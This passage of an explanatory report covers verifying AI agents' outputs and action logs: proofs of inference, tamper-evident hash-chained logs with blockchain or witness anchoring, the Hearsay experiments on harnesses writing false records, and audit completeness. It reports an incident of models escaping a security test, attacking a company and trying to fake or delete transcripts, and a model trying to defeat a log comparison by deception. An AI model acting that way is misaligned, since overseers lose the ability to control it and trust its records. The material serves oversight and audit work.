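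The rounds still take time, because each side must have a chance to respond. *A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a time limit like a chess clock, with one week in total for each side. Splitting the range into more pieces reduces the number of rounds. With 1,000 pieces per round, a billion steps need only three rounds, but each side has to post 999 hashes in each one.

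Designers also disagree about what should count as a step. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), opML breaks the program into small units and compiles the disputed one into simple processor instructions. *Verde* (2025) first finds the disputed training or inference step, then a single operator within it, such as one matrix multiplication. Verde's method takes fewer rounds, but the referee has more to compute at the end, which may be too much for an ordinary contract.

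A simple virtual machine executes instructions one after another, whereas language models are fast because GPUs do thousands of calculations at once. Mirkin, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed Arbigraph to allow this parallel work while still letting a contract settle disputes about the calculation. In their tests on language models and matrix multiplication, the gain from parallel work grew in proportion to the size of the matrices. They also deployed the system on the public blockchain Avalanche to measure its cost.

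Optimistic verification works if at least one honest checker is watching and has enough money for the deposit. This is a weaker requirement than the honest majority that a vote needs, but it can still be hard to meet. The checker needs the weights, the prompt and suitable hardware, so outsiders can't check a secret model. It also needs a reason to do the work. If a check costs 1 cent and catching a false result earns $50, checking pays only when more than one result in 5,000 is false. A system that deters all cheating therefore leaves its checkers with nothing to earn, and if they stop watching, cheating becomes safe again. The retailer has a reason to check because its own money is at stake, but it would have to rerun the model for every payment.

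*Fortytwo* reports that one service of this kind, ORA, has processed millions of requests without a successful attack. That is reassuring only if people checked a good share of the results, because nobody would have challenged a false result that went unchecked.

### When honest machines disagree

Rerunning a model can also produce a different answer even when nobody has cheated. Computers round floating-point numbers after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in an order that depends on its software and on how many requests it is handling together. The differences are tiny, but if two words are nearly tied, they can change which one the model picks, and every later word may then change too. An honest provider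 could therefore lose its deposit because an honest checker reran the model on a different GPU.

*Verde* fixes the order of operations so that different hardware produces identical bits. This makes inference deterministic but slower. The AI companies DeepSeek and Thinking Machines already use deterministic software in production training runs. Thinking Machines puts the slowdown at about 5%, and DeepSeek calls it minimal. To settle disputes between strangers, however, everyone must use the same deterministic software, and a provider may not want to give up its own optimised version.

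*TAO* (2025) allows small differences instead. The provider commits in advance to a tolerance for each operator, and the dispute procedure looks for an operator whose results differ by more than that. A mathematical limit on rounding errors then decides the dispute or, where that limit is too loose to be useful, a committee reruns the operator and votes. The method was meant to replace voting, so it may still require a vote, but only on one operator's result.

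### Trusted hardware and fingerprints

Trusted hardware avoids both large proofs and long waits. The provider runs the model in a protected part of a chip that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip hashes the loaded software and signs the hash with a key from the manufacturer, producing a signed statement called an attestation. In *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025), a contract keeps a list of accepted hashes for each model and checks attestations against it. Other participants can still rerun the model and open a dispute, which guards against a compromised chip.

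Song objects that attestation moves the trust to the chip vendor. If somebody extracts a key or finds a flaw in the chip's internal software, they can sign false attestations that look genuine. Attestation also requires particular GPUs and doesn't work on other AI chips such as Google's TPUs.

A fingerprint is a compact summary of the values inside a model as it generates a reply. In Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues' *TopLoc* (2025), similar values give similar fingerprints, so a checker can rerun the model and compare fingerprints without needing an exact match. In tests, the method caught every change made to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. Checking is faster than generating the reply because the checker already has the text and can process all its tokens at once. But the checker needs the model's weights, and a provider that knows the method might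 find a change the tests didn't cover.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes sampling the model's internal values instead of summarising them. The provider commits to all the values in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals only those along some paths through the network. Checking these takes about 12 milliseconds, but the other values go unchecked.

| Method | Delay | Cost | What the user must trust | Privacy |
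|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | Minutes | About 70 to 95 times normal GPU time with FlashProve | The cryptography and the checking software | Can hide the weights |
| Optimistic verification | Often a week, longer if disputed | Low without a dispute, apart from the checkers' reruns | At least one honest, active checker | Checkers need the weights and the prompt |
| Hardware attestation | Almost none | Close to normal inference | The chip's maker, its keys and its physical security | Hides the weights and prompt from the machine's owner |
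| Statistical fingerprint | As long as a check takes | Less than generating the reply again | The checker, and tests that cover the likely forms of cheating | The checker needs the weights and the prompt |

Attestation is the practical choice for a payment between two companies that already trust the same chip vendor. Fingerprints suit spot checks of open models, whose weights anyone can download. A zero-knowledge proof is worth the extra computation when the model is secret and the user won't rely on the provider or a chip maker. Optimistic verification makes sense only if the payment can wait.

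### A valid proof of a wrong answer

Even a perfect proof attached to the freight agent's message would show only that the claimed model produced the reply and that nobody altered it. The proof would still be valid if the model had misread the packing list.

The prompt can also contain false information, because an agent's prompt usually includes the results of tool calls, such as a web page or a warehouse's stock count. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) warn that a provider that also runs these tools can invent their results to steer the agent. Earlier proof systems for language models check only the calculation inside the model, so a reply based on an invented stock count would pass verification. Song also states that FlashProve-Next does not guarantee that outside tools' results are true. Proving that a particular website sent a particular page would solve part of this problem, but the page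 could still be wrong.

A commitment also does not show that the model is fair. The freight company could commit to a model it had trained to favour high counts. As Lim and Yong put it, a commitment binds "particular weights, not a marketing name". If the weights are public, anyone can recompute the commitment from them and confirm that it is the expected model. If they are secret, the customer has to rely on the provider's word or on an evaluator who has tested the committed version.

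One of the best reasons to have such proofs is that evaluators could confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get, which they currently can't do. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds that users could detect a routing service that secretly substitutes another model, or an attacker who tampers with replies. Customers can check a proof themselves, so none of these uses needs a blockchain for that step. A public ledger would help by showing everyone the same commitment, so that the provider can't give the evaluator one model's commitment and the customers another's.

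Proofs could also improve the votes described earlier. If the seven freight agents had to prove which model they used, the retailer would see that five ran the same one and could treat their agreement as closer to one independent reading than five. An operator could get around this by slightly changing a few weights, which produces a new commitment for practically the same model.

Proof that a certain model produced an output is most useful to a contract when the parties have agreed in advance to accept that model's decision. If the freight company and the retailer name a model as their arbitrator, they have accepted its mistakes, but not a reply that one of them made up. Proving that the model gave the ruling would cost 6.4 cents, a small expense on an $800 shipment.

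## The Agent Flight Recorder: when a signed log needs a blockchain

A proof of inference covers a single reply, but disputes about agents often concern a sequence of actions: what the agent read, who approved its plan and which command it then ran. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a log designed for such disputes. The company that runs the agent keeps the events, and the software regularly anchors them by publishing a 32-byte hash on a blockchain. Most of the design works without the blockchain, so it is a good case for asking when a signed log needs one.

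Whoever controls the computer that stores a log can rewrite the log, and the agents themselves may have that control. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of an internal security test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reported that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board. The investigators also documented attempts to fake, edit or delete the transcripts.

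### The eight fields of an event

The recorder intercepts each tool call and writes an event with eight fields. For the freight agent's message about the lamps, they might look like this:

| Field | What it holds | Freight example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The action the model proposed | Tell the retailer "400 lamps" |
| Policy evaluation | The automatic checks on the proposal, and their verdicts | The rule on outgoing messages allowed it |
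| Human approval | Who approved it, what they saw and when | A dispatcher approved it at 14:02 |
| Execution | The exact call that ran | The message as sent |
| Effects | What the call returned or changed | The retailer's server confirmed receipt |
| Context | The sources the agent used, with their hashes | The hash of the scanned packing list |
| Code | Hashes of the agent's software and tools | The hash of the freight agent's current version |
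| Delegation | Which agent asked for the action, and the hash of the event in which it asked | The retailer's agent had requested a count |

The recorder stores intent, approval and execution in separate fields, so an investigator can see whether the agent ran what the dispatcher approved. They could use the context field to find the blurred packing list. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it.

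The delegation field helps put events from different companies in order, since an event that contains the hash of a request must have come after that request. The blockchain can't establish this order by itself because, as Brömme notes, the order of transactions on a chain can depend on fees and network delays.

To test how well the fields help investigators, Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated logs. Searching a plain log's text for safety checks returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant. A query on the policy field returned only that one. This benefit comes entirely from the fields, so an ordinary database that had them would provide it too.

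### From events to an anchor

The recorder splits each event into a payload and a short record. The payload contains the full content, which the recorder can encrypt and store separately. The record contains the payload's hash, a sequence number, basic details such as the tool's name, and the hash of the previous record, which links the records into a hash chain. The software must write every event in one fixed format, because two programs that ordered the same fields differently would compute different hashes.

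After a set number of events, such as 100, the recorder builds a Merkle tree over the batch. It then combines the tree's root, M(t), with the result from the previous batch:

R(t) = H( M(t) ‖ R(t−1) )

The symbol ‖ means that the software joins the two values before hashing them. The first batch has no earlier value, so the software uses 32 zero bytes instead. Each R(t), called an epoch root, depends on every record since the log began. An outsider who holds only the latest root can therefore detect a change anywhere in the earlier history.

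The software sends the root R(t), but no event content, to a smart contract of about 30 lines on a layer 2 chain. The contract stores the root, a link to the previous root, the batch number, the sender's address and the time.

Each payload has its own encryption key, which the recorder derives from a key for the whole batch. The company can therefore let an auditor read three events and keep the others secret. But anyone who obtains the batch key can read the entire batch.

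An attacker who takes over the computer can rewrite any events recorded since the last anchor and write false ones from then on. At one event per second, a batch of 100 leaves at most 100 seconds of events exposed. An agent that acts ten times a day would need ten days to fill the same batch, so a slow agent should anchor on a timer instead. Brömme suggests immediately anchoring high-risk events, such as human approvals and data transfers, and anchoring routine messages in periodic batches.

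### Checking one disputed event

Suppose the retailer has paid for 400 lamps and received 40. The freight company says that its agent reported 40 all along, and shows an arbitrator event 4,217 from its log. With batches of 100, numbered from zero, this event belongs to batch 42. The check works as follows:

1. The freight company hands over the event's record, the encrypted payload and its key, seven neighbouring hashes from the Merkle tree, and the previous epoch root, R(41).
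2. The arbitrator's software decrypts the payload, hashes it and compares the result with the payload hash in the record.
3. It hashes the record and combines the result with the seven neighbouring hashes to get M(42).
4. It computes H( M(42) ‖ R(41) ) and compares this with the root that the contract stores for batch 42 under the freight company's address.
5. It checks that the link in each anchor matches the anchor before it.

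If the company changed 400 to 40 only in the payload, step 2 fails. If it also updated the record, step 3 produces a different root and step 4 fails. If it refuses to hand over the payload, the arbitrator can confirm that the record is genuine but can't read the message.

If every step succeeds, the event existed in this form no later than the time of the anchor, but the number in it might still be wrong.

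### What the recorder costs

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the recorder on one Apple computer, using 30 runs of 10,000 simulated events and adding one layer at a time:

| Version | Median time per event | 99th percentile | Bytes per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 µs | 0.03 ms | 272 |
| Eight fields in a compact format | 6.0 µs | 0.01 ms | 476 |
| With a hash chain | 48.2 µs | 0.08 ms | 477 |
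| With Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 |
| With signed anchors | 47.6 µs | 30 ms | 512 |

The full system takes about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, which is about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes more than a plain log. The paper describes the totals as the added overhead. The time is also a median, so it doesn't reflect the work of closing a batch, which falls on every hundredth event. If one event in 100 takes 30 milliseconds, the average is over 0.3 milliseconds, several times the median but still short compared with a typical call to a language model. The timings exclude the network, though a working system could send its anchors in the background.

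To measure the blockchain fee, Bindschaedler and colleagues sent 100 anchors to a test version of Base, a layer 2 network. Each used 91,800 gas on average. They then estimated the cost of anchoring 100,000 events, assuming one event per second:

| Events per batch | Time between anchors | Cost on layer 1 | Cost on layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
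| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $688.50 | $0.23 |

The estimates assume that ether, Ethereum's currency, costs $2,500, and that a unit of gas costs 30 gwei on layer 1 and 0.01 gwei on layer 2. (A gwei is a billionth of an ether.) One anchor on layer 2 then costs

91,800 × 0.01 gwei × $2,500 per ether ≈ $0.0023

and 1,000 anchors cost $2.30. This is the whole of the published figure, so it leaves out the charge for posting data to layer 1. According to Base, every transaction pays that charge as well, and it is typically higher than the fee for execution. Under the paper's other assumptions, the true cost would then be more than $4.60. The extra charge depends on Ethereum's current fees and on the transaction's size after compression, as Base's *L2 Execution Engine* explains, and hashes hardly compress. Optimism, another layer 2 network, also charges for layer 1 data.

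The layer 1 estimate may be far too high for 2026. In the agent registries that Xiong and colleagues studied, the typical fee for posting a rating was about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and 0.27 cents on Base. If an anchor cost the same as a rating, 1,000 anchors would cost about $55 on Ethereum and $2.70 on Base. This is only a rough check because ratings and anchors use different amounts of gas, but it suggests layer 2 saves much less than the factor of 3,000 in the paper.

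### What the tampering tests measured

Bindschaedler and colleagues also tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two, and ran their checking software. It raised no false alarms, and detected these shares of the attacks:

| Attack | No hash chain | Hash chain | Merkle trees added | Anchors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
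| Change the order | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed changes to the last event because no later event contained its hash. The Merkle tree detected these changes because the recorder had hashed the event into the tree when it closed the batch.

These results assume an attacker who changes an event without recomputing the hashes. An operator who also recomputes them creates a fork, a second history that shares its beginning with the first and passes every internal check. Only the last row of the table therefore matters for a dishonest operator.

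Only the anchored version detected forks. The researchers anchored one history, wrote a different one with a separate recorder, and compared the second with the anchored roots. All ten forks necessarily failed to match, because different events produce different hashes. The comparison would also have detected the forks if the researchers had emailed the first set of roots to a colleague. They acknowledge that they didn't test alternatives without a blockchain, such as signed digests or timestamps. The experiment therefore shows that somebody outside the company needs a copy of the root, but not that the copy has to be on a blockchain.

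### Other places to keep the root

The simplest alternative is a **signed digest**. The freight company signs each root and sends it to its customers, its insurer or anyone else who might need it later. Two different signed roots for batch 42 would prove misconduct, but only if the recipients keep and compare them.

**A timestamping authority** receives a hash, adds the time and signs both. It never sees the events. If the authority is honest, its stamp stops the company from inventing a log later and backdating it. However, the authority will stamp any hash, so the company could have the roots of two conflicting logs stamped on the same day and later show only the one that suits it.

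**A transparency log with witnesses.** Certificate Transparency makes every entry public, which would be unacceptable for private business messages. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), a draft internet standard, proposes keeping the entries private and sending only signed summaries, called checkpoints, to independent witnesses. Each witness stores the last checkpoint it accepted and signs a new one only if it receives proof that the new log extends the old one. A witness will therefore reject a forked log even if the log passes its own internal checks. Mih adds that a witness run by the log's own operator doesn't count.

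A company might still show different histories to different witnesses, so a verifier should require signatures from a quorum. If it requires 10 of 15 witnesses, two conflicting checkpoints need 20 signatures between them, so at least five witnesses must have signed both. If it requires only seven, the company can show each history to a separate group of seven, and both will pass even though every witness is honest. Byzantine agreement relies on the same overlap between quorums, but here the witnesses don't have to run a consensus protocol or see the events.

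Small witness networks already exist. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes one with 15 witness devices held by trusted custodians. A single team, TrustFabric, operates the network, so the witnesses are less independent than 15 separately run ones would be.

The software is also fairly simple. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda used fewer than 500 lines of code to add a transparency log to a service for looking up encryption keys. Users can check a proof without contacting the log again. Valsorda warns that such logs are useless unless somebody monitors them, and the same is true of anchors on a blockchain.

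**A copy held by the other party.** The retailer received the freight agent's message, so it can keep the signed original. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service an agent calls sign a receipt, encrypt it for the agent's owner, and publish it to a log with witnesses. The owner can then check what the agent did without relying on the agent's own records. Receipts cover only what passed between the two sides, so they wouldn't show whether a dispatcher had approved the message. Each company could cover internal events too by attaching the latest signed root of its log to every message it sends.

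Companies can combine these methods. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) records each agent run as a signed, timestamped package and logs the packages in a Merkle tree whose checkpoints independent witnesses sign. It detected all three kinds of tampering in its tests without a blockchain. Whoever holds the signing key can still sign a false package, and no later check will detect it.

| Method | What it relies on | When it exposes a fork |
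|---|---|---|
| Signed digest | Recipients who keep the digests | When recipients compare them |
| Timestamping authority | The authority's honesty | Only if somebody finds both stamped versions |
| Log with witnesses | Enough honest, independent witnesses | When a witness refuses to sign |
| Other party's copy | That party keeping its copy | When the parties compare records |
| Blockchain anchor | The chain, and knowing the right contract and sender | When somebody compares the log with the anchor |

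All these methods protect only what the company submits. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that even independent checkpoints can't show that a company's own log is complete.

### PunkGo: a log for one person's computer

Zhang (2026) argues in *Right to History* that people are entitled to a verifiable record of every agent action on their own computers. Zhang's program, PunkGo, keeps such a record without a blockchain. When an agent submits an action, PunkGo checks whether the agent may act on that file or service and has enough activity budget left. It then adds the action to a Merkle tree and returns a receipt. For risky actions, it can wait for the owner's approval. A rejected request still uses a fifth of the budget the action would have used, which discourages repeated requests.

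On a desktop computer, PunkGo's median time per action was between 0.7 and 1.3 milliseconds, and it handled about 400 actions per second. A proof that one entry belonged to a log of 10,000 needed 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. Producing the proof took about 19 milliseconds because PunkGo loads every hash in the log each time. These times aren't directly comparable with the Flight Recorder's, since PunkGo updates its database and Merkle tree after every action.

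Zhang rejects a blockchain because the aim is to protect one person's history from untrusted agents. No rival organisations need to agree on that history, so a consensus protocol would only add delay and extra machines.

The main weakness is that anyone with full control of the computer can stop PunkGo, edit its database and rebuild the tree. In one test, Zhang changed an event directly in the database, and the proof failed against the original root. The test detected the change because the original root was still available. Zhang suggests publishing the root from time to time or giving it to a trusted third party, and the program already exports signed roots for this purpose. The owner could email one to a friend every evening.

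PunkGo also doesn't record the actions it refuses. In a test with 20 attempted actions, five broke the rules, and none of the five appeared in the log. Zhang argues that the budget limits such attempts, but according to the paper, the program refuses a forbidden action before deducting anything from the budget. An investigator would probably want to know that an agent had tried to change system files five times. The Flight Recorder handles this better because its policy field can record a refusal.

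### One company, two companies and strangers

Wüst and Gervais, in *Do you need a Blockchain?*, offer a flow chart for deciding when to use one. A writer, in their terms, is anyone who can add data to the system. Applied to three settings for agent logs, the chart gives these answers:

| Question | One company | Two companies with an agreed auditor | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there more than one writer? | No | Yes | Yes |
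| Can they use a trusted third party that is always online? | Not needed | Yes | No |
| Are all the writers known? | Not needed | Not needed | No |
| Recommendation | Ordinary database | Database run by the third party | Public blockchain |

(If the writers are known but don't trust each other, the chart recommends a permissioned blockchain. If they do trust each other, it recommends a shared database.)

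For one company, Bindschaedler and colleagues agree, and recommend a hash chain on storage where nobody can overwrite old entries. If the company's agents or administrators might gain control of that storage, the company should also send the log's roots elsewhere. A timestamping authority would be enough, as long as the company wants an honest record.

When two companies have an auditor, it can keep just the roots instead of running the whole database. At 100 events per batch, the roots for 100,000 events take 32 kilobytes. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a transparency log or timestamping authority may be simpler and cheaper than a blockchain in this setting.

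The recommendation for strangers is less convincing. Wüst and Gervais had in mind writers who change the same data, as when two people try to spend from one account and everyone has to agree on which payment came first. Agent logs don't conflict in this way, because the freight company and the retailer each write only to their own log. They need to publish their roots somewhere neither controls, and a blockchain is one such place.

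Gerard (2018), in *Do you need a Blockchain?*, objects that the chart is too favorable to blockchains in general. For example, thousands of people, many of them strangers, contribute to the source code of the Linux operating system, and they can't all depend on a central server that is always online. If every contributor counts as a writer, the chart leads to a public blockchain. The programmers instead use Git, which links versions by their hashes and has no consensus protocol.

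Wüst and Gervais doubt that supply chains need a blockchain. A worker or machine has to record that the goods have arrived, which raises the oracle problem again. If the companies trust whoever enters the data, they can use a shared database instead.

### Does a blockchain remove the need for prior agreement?

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that every method they compare, except anchoring on a public blockchain, requires the parties to agree in advance on whose key, log or timestamping service to trust.

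But a verifier still has to know which contract and which sender's address belong to the freight company. The company publishes these outside the blockchain, for instance in a signed document. If one address submits two roots for the same batch, the earlier one counts. A dishonest company can get around this rule by using two addresses. It could pay the fee twice to anchor one log that records 400 and another that records 40. Once a dispute begins, it could reveal only the address whose log helps its case, and every step of the arbitrator's check would succeed.

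The retailer can prevent this by getting the address in writing before any dispute, perhaps in the sales contract. This requires the two sides to agree on the company's identity beforehand, even if they never discuss which blockchain to trust. Mih's design has the same limitation, because witnesses can't prove that a company has only one log.

The blockchain also doesn't store the events. If the freight company deletes its payloads and nobody else has a copy, the anchor proves only that a log existed. Bindschaedler and colleagues state both conditions and limit their claim to where the parties publish their roots.

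A company could also anchor its log without a blockchain. Surety published its hashes in the *New York Times*, which required no agreement between the parties to a later dispute, since anyone could find an old newspaper. A court could also accept a stamp from a well-known timestamping authority that neither side had chosen. A public blockchain has practical advantages over both, because anyone can publish on it without opening an account with a company, and many independent computers keep the record. These advantages are somewhat weaker on layer 2 networks, many of which rely on a single computer to order their transactions. If that computer leaves out an anchor, the company may have to submit it through layer 1.

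The blockchain is most useful when the person checking the log trusts neither side. Suppose an insurer suspects that the freight company and the retailer have jointly invented a shipment to claim for missing lamps. The two companies could rewrite both logs and sign each other's roots with old dates, so the insurer couldn't rely on their copies. A timestamp would expose the backdating unless the timestamping authority was also involved, while a blockchain anchor would expose it without relying on any single authority.

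Anchoring a log costs a few dollars per 100,000 events, which a company that expects such disputes can easily afford. The company would have to protect another private key and keep enough ether in the account to pay the fees. To make the anchors useful to an insurer, it should name its smart contract and address in the insurance policy from the start and store copies of the encrypted payloads with someone else.

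## The Hearsay experiments: what a sealed record shows when its writer is wrong

An anchored log can show an insurer that nobody has rewritten it since a certain date, but not that it was correct on that date, because the harness that ran the agent also wrote the entries. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. The researchers made a harness write false records, asked people and language models to spot altered ones, and built an independent record for comparison. The title refers to the courtroom rule that a party's own account of its conduct doesn't prove what happened.

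### Valid hash chains over false records

Dai and colleagues first audited 16 agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They looked for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, and found none. Three of the frameworks keep an append-only log, but the framework writes it. The other 13 keep no such log.

A language model read the source code and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from a second company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and gave partial credit on the last. People did not recheck these particular verdicts. The audit left out products with private source code, such as Claude Code.

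The next experiment tested whether sealing a record makes it more reliable. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding agent, and made the harness write false records in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it added a claim the model had never made, that the agent had rerun all the tests and they had passed. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

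This was bound to happen, since a hash chain covers whatever entries the harness gives it.

Records can also be misleading when nobody has tampered with the software. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per turn. If a model sends more than one in a reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. These rejections left gaps in the records of 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Everything in those records was true, but nothing marked the gaps.

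Suppose the freight agent ran on such a harness, and its model made two calls in one reply, one to message the retailer and one to check the warehouse's count. The harness would reject both calls, and the model might then send only the message. An investigator reading the log would conclude that the model had never tried to check the count.

Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records from five harnesses with an outside account of the same runs. They found 33 records that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

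### What readers notice

A careful reader might still spot a false record. Dai and colleagues gave records of coding tasks to three language models and a panel of people. The records were informative, since the models named the software fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code.

The readers were much worse at noticing changes. Dai and colleagues altered one entry in each of 115 records, subtly enough that a strong model shown both versions couldn't reliably pick out the altered one.

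| Reader | Altered records called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Even the best of these results would be of little use for routine screening. If one record in 100 had been altered, only about one in 11 of the records Claude Sonnet 5 flagged would have been altered.

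The models also overestimated their evidence. Each had to quote the passages it relied on and state whether anything beyond the agent's own words supported its answer. The share of quotations they said had such support was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the share that did.

### A second writer outside the harness

Whatever a harness records, it has to call the model and act on the computer. Dai and colleagues placed a **second writer** at these two points. It is a separate program that the harness can't control, and it keeps its own ledger of

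- every request the harness sends to the model and every reply it gets back
- every process the harness starts, every file it changes, and each process's exit code, a number that shows whether the process succeeded

The ledger is an ordinary database with a hash chain and a public timestamp, so it needs no blockchain. After a run, software splits both accounts into units, such as one model reply or one tool result, and compares them in both directions. If L is the set of units in the ledger and R the set in the harness's record, then

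omitted = L − R, and invented or changed = R − L

Dai and colleagues call the second comparison the reverse check. Some text, such as an error message the harness wrote itself, belongs only in the harness's record, so each record format also needs a short list of exemptions.

In the freight case, suppose the model replied that the scan was hard to read and that somebody should ask the warehouse. The harness's record omits this and adds that the warehouse confirmed 400 lamps. The first comparison detects the missing warning, and the reverse check detects the invented confirmation.

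Logging only the model's traffic would not be enough, because a harness can also give the model false information. Dai and colleagues built a harness that changed failed test results to passes before they reached the model or the ledger. But the ledger also held the test's exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide and raised no false alarms in 14 control runs.

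### How well the comparison worked

Dai and colleagues tested the comparison on several sets of records:

| Records | Alterations found | Unaltered records flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|
| Aider writing falsely | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Runs with DeepSeek V4, five formats | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 with exemptions added later |
| Runs with GPT-5.5, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
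| Two more harnesses, tested later | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The second row has two false-alarm figures because Dai and colleagues wrote some of the exemptions after seeing those records. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the reverse check flagged almost a third of the unaltered records. Most of these false alarms occurred because the last tool result of a run never goes back to the model, so the ledger of model traffic has no copy of it. Dai and colleagues had allowed for this in one record format and later extended the exemption to two more. The figure of one false alarm is therefore too optimistic as a forecast for new records.

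The third row is a better test because every rule and exemption was fixed before the runs. The first comparison flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered records, but these flags were correct because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls from those records. With no false alarms in 84 records, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%.

Dai and colleagues had a model try to defeat the comparison by deception. The model found one weakness, and a small repair stopped all of its later attempts.

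The second writer also can't detect a change to the last tool result of a run, except through the exit code. The prompts that a harness writes have no independent witness, so the reverse check doesn't cover them. All the tests used coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so they don't show how many exemptions a harness would need if it handled email and payments for weeks.

The method also assumes that whoever runs the second writer is honest. If the freight company runs both the harness and the second writer, it could rewrite both accounts. The model's provider may have a copy of the model calls that the company can't change. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the GPT-5.5 runs, and every one matched the ledger byte for byte. These copies cover only the model's traffic, so they would not show which programs the harness ran.

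### Integrity is not completeness

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries, and it is complete if it contains every event it should. Companies often need to prove claims that require both, such as that a person approved every email their agent sent. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that signatures, hash chains and checkpoints of a company's own entries cannot establish such claims.

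The proof compares two possible histories of the same month:

1. In history A, the agent sent two emails, both approved, and its log lists both.
2. In history B, the agent also sent a third email without approval, and its log leaves this one out.
3. The two logs are identical. So are their signatures, hashes and checkpoints, because the company produces all of these from the entries it submits.
4. An auditor's verdict is a function f of the records R. Since R(A) = R(B), it follows that f(R(A)) = f(R(B)).
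5. If the verdict is "every email complied", it is wrong in history B. If it is "some email did not comply", it is wrong in history A. A method that never gives a wrong verdict must therefore answer "undecidable".

The argument doesn't depend on how strong the cryptography is, so publishing the checkpoints on a blockchain would not change it. The auditor needs a record that would differ between the two histories and is written by someone other than the audited party.

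Disproving the claim is easier because a single exception is enough. If an independent record shows that the agent sent an email, and a complete list of approvals has none that covers it, the claim is false even if other records are missing.

### One email policy and three record-keepers

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* illustrates this with an invented firm whose agent emails documents. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". An auditor can't test this because it doesn't specify a period, a policy or the records needed to check it. The paper rewrites the claim to say that, before the agent sent each email with an attachment outside the firm in March, a person had given an approval that named the recipient and the exact file.

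Three parties keep records. The agent writes its own log, an authorization server records approvals, and a mail gateway records every email that leaves the firm, with a hash of each attachment. The evidence then leads to different findings:

| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| The agent's settings include an approval step and allow email to any address | Undecidable, because settings don't show what the agent sent |
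| The server recorded an approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the same file to the same recipient at 10:02:15 | This email complied |
| The agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm an email to a press address, and the gateway delivered it, but the server has no approval | This email broke the policy, so the claim is false |
| The agent's entry for an email names no approval, and the server has lost its log for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
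| The agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway shows four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

In the third row, the click doesn't count as an approval because only the agent's own interface recorded it. The finding also depends on the server's log being complete, since otherwise the approval might just be missing from the log.

In the last row, the agent may have sent the fourth email without logging it, or a person may have used the same account. The gateway shows that the log doesn't account for every email, which checking the signatures can't reveal. The gateway would also have to record which program sent the email to settle who sent it.

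The proof treats the server and the gateway as independent because other teams run them. That may satisfy the firm's auditor, but a customer suing the firm would have less reason to accept it, since all three record-keepers work for the firm. The gateway proves completeness only if the agent has no other way to send email, such as a personal webmail account.

A blockchain can do the gateway's job for actions that take place on it. If the freight company's agent pays in tokens, the chain records each transfer whether or not the harness does. But an email or a phone call would appear on the chain only if the company entered it. Even for payments, the auditor would need to know every account the company uses.

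### What European law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically for as long as they exist. The requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

*Article 12 Record-Keeping*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires these logs to help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and to help monitor it once it is in use. *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, also reproduced by the firm, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

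*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who has to write them. A harness that keeps its own log could therefore meet the recording duty without giving an outsider anything to check the log against. The freight agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so the retailer would have to ask for suitable records in its contract.

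### A complete record of an honest mistake

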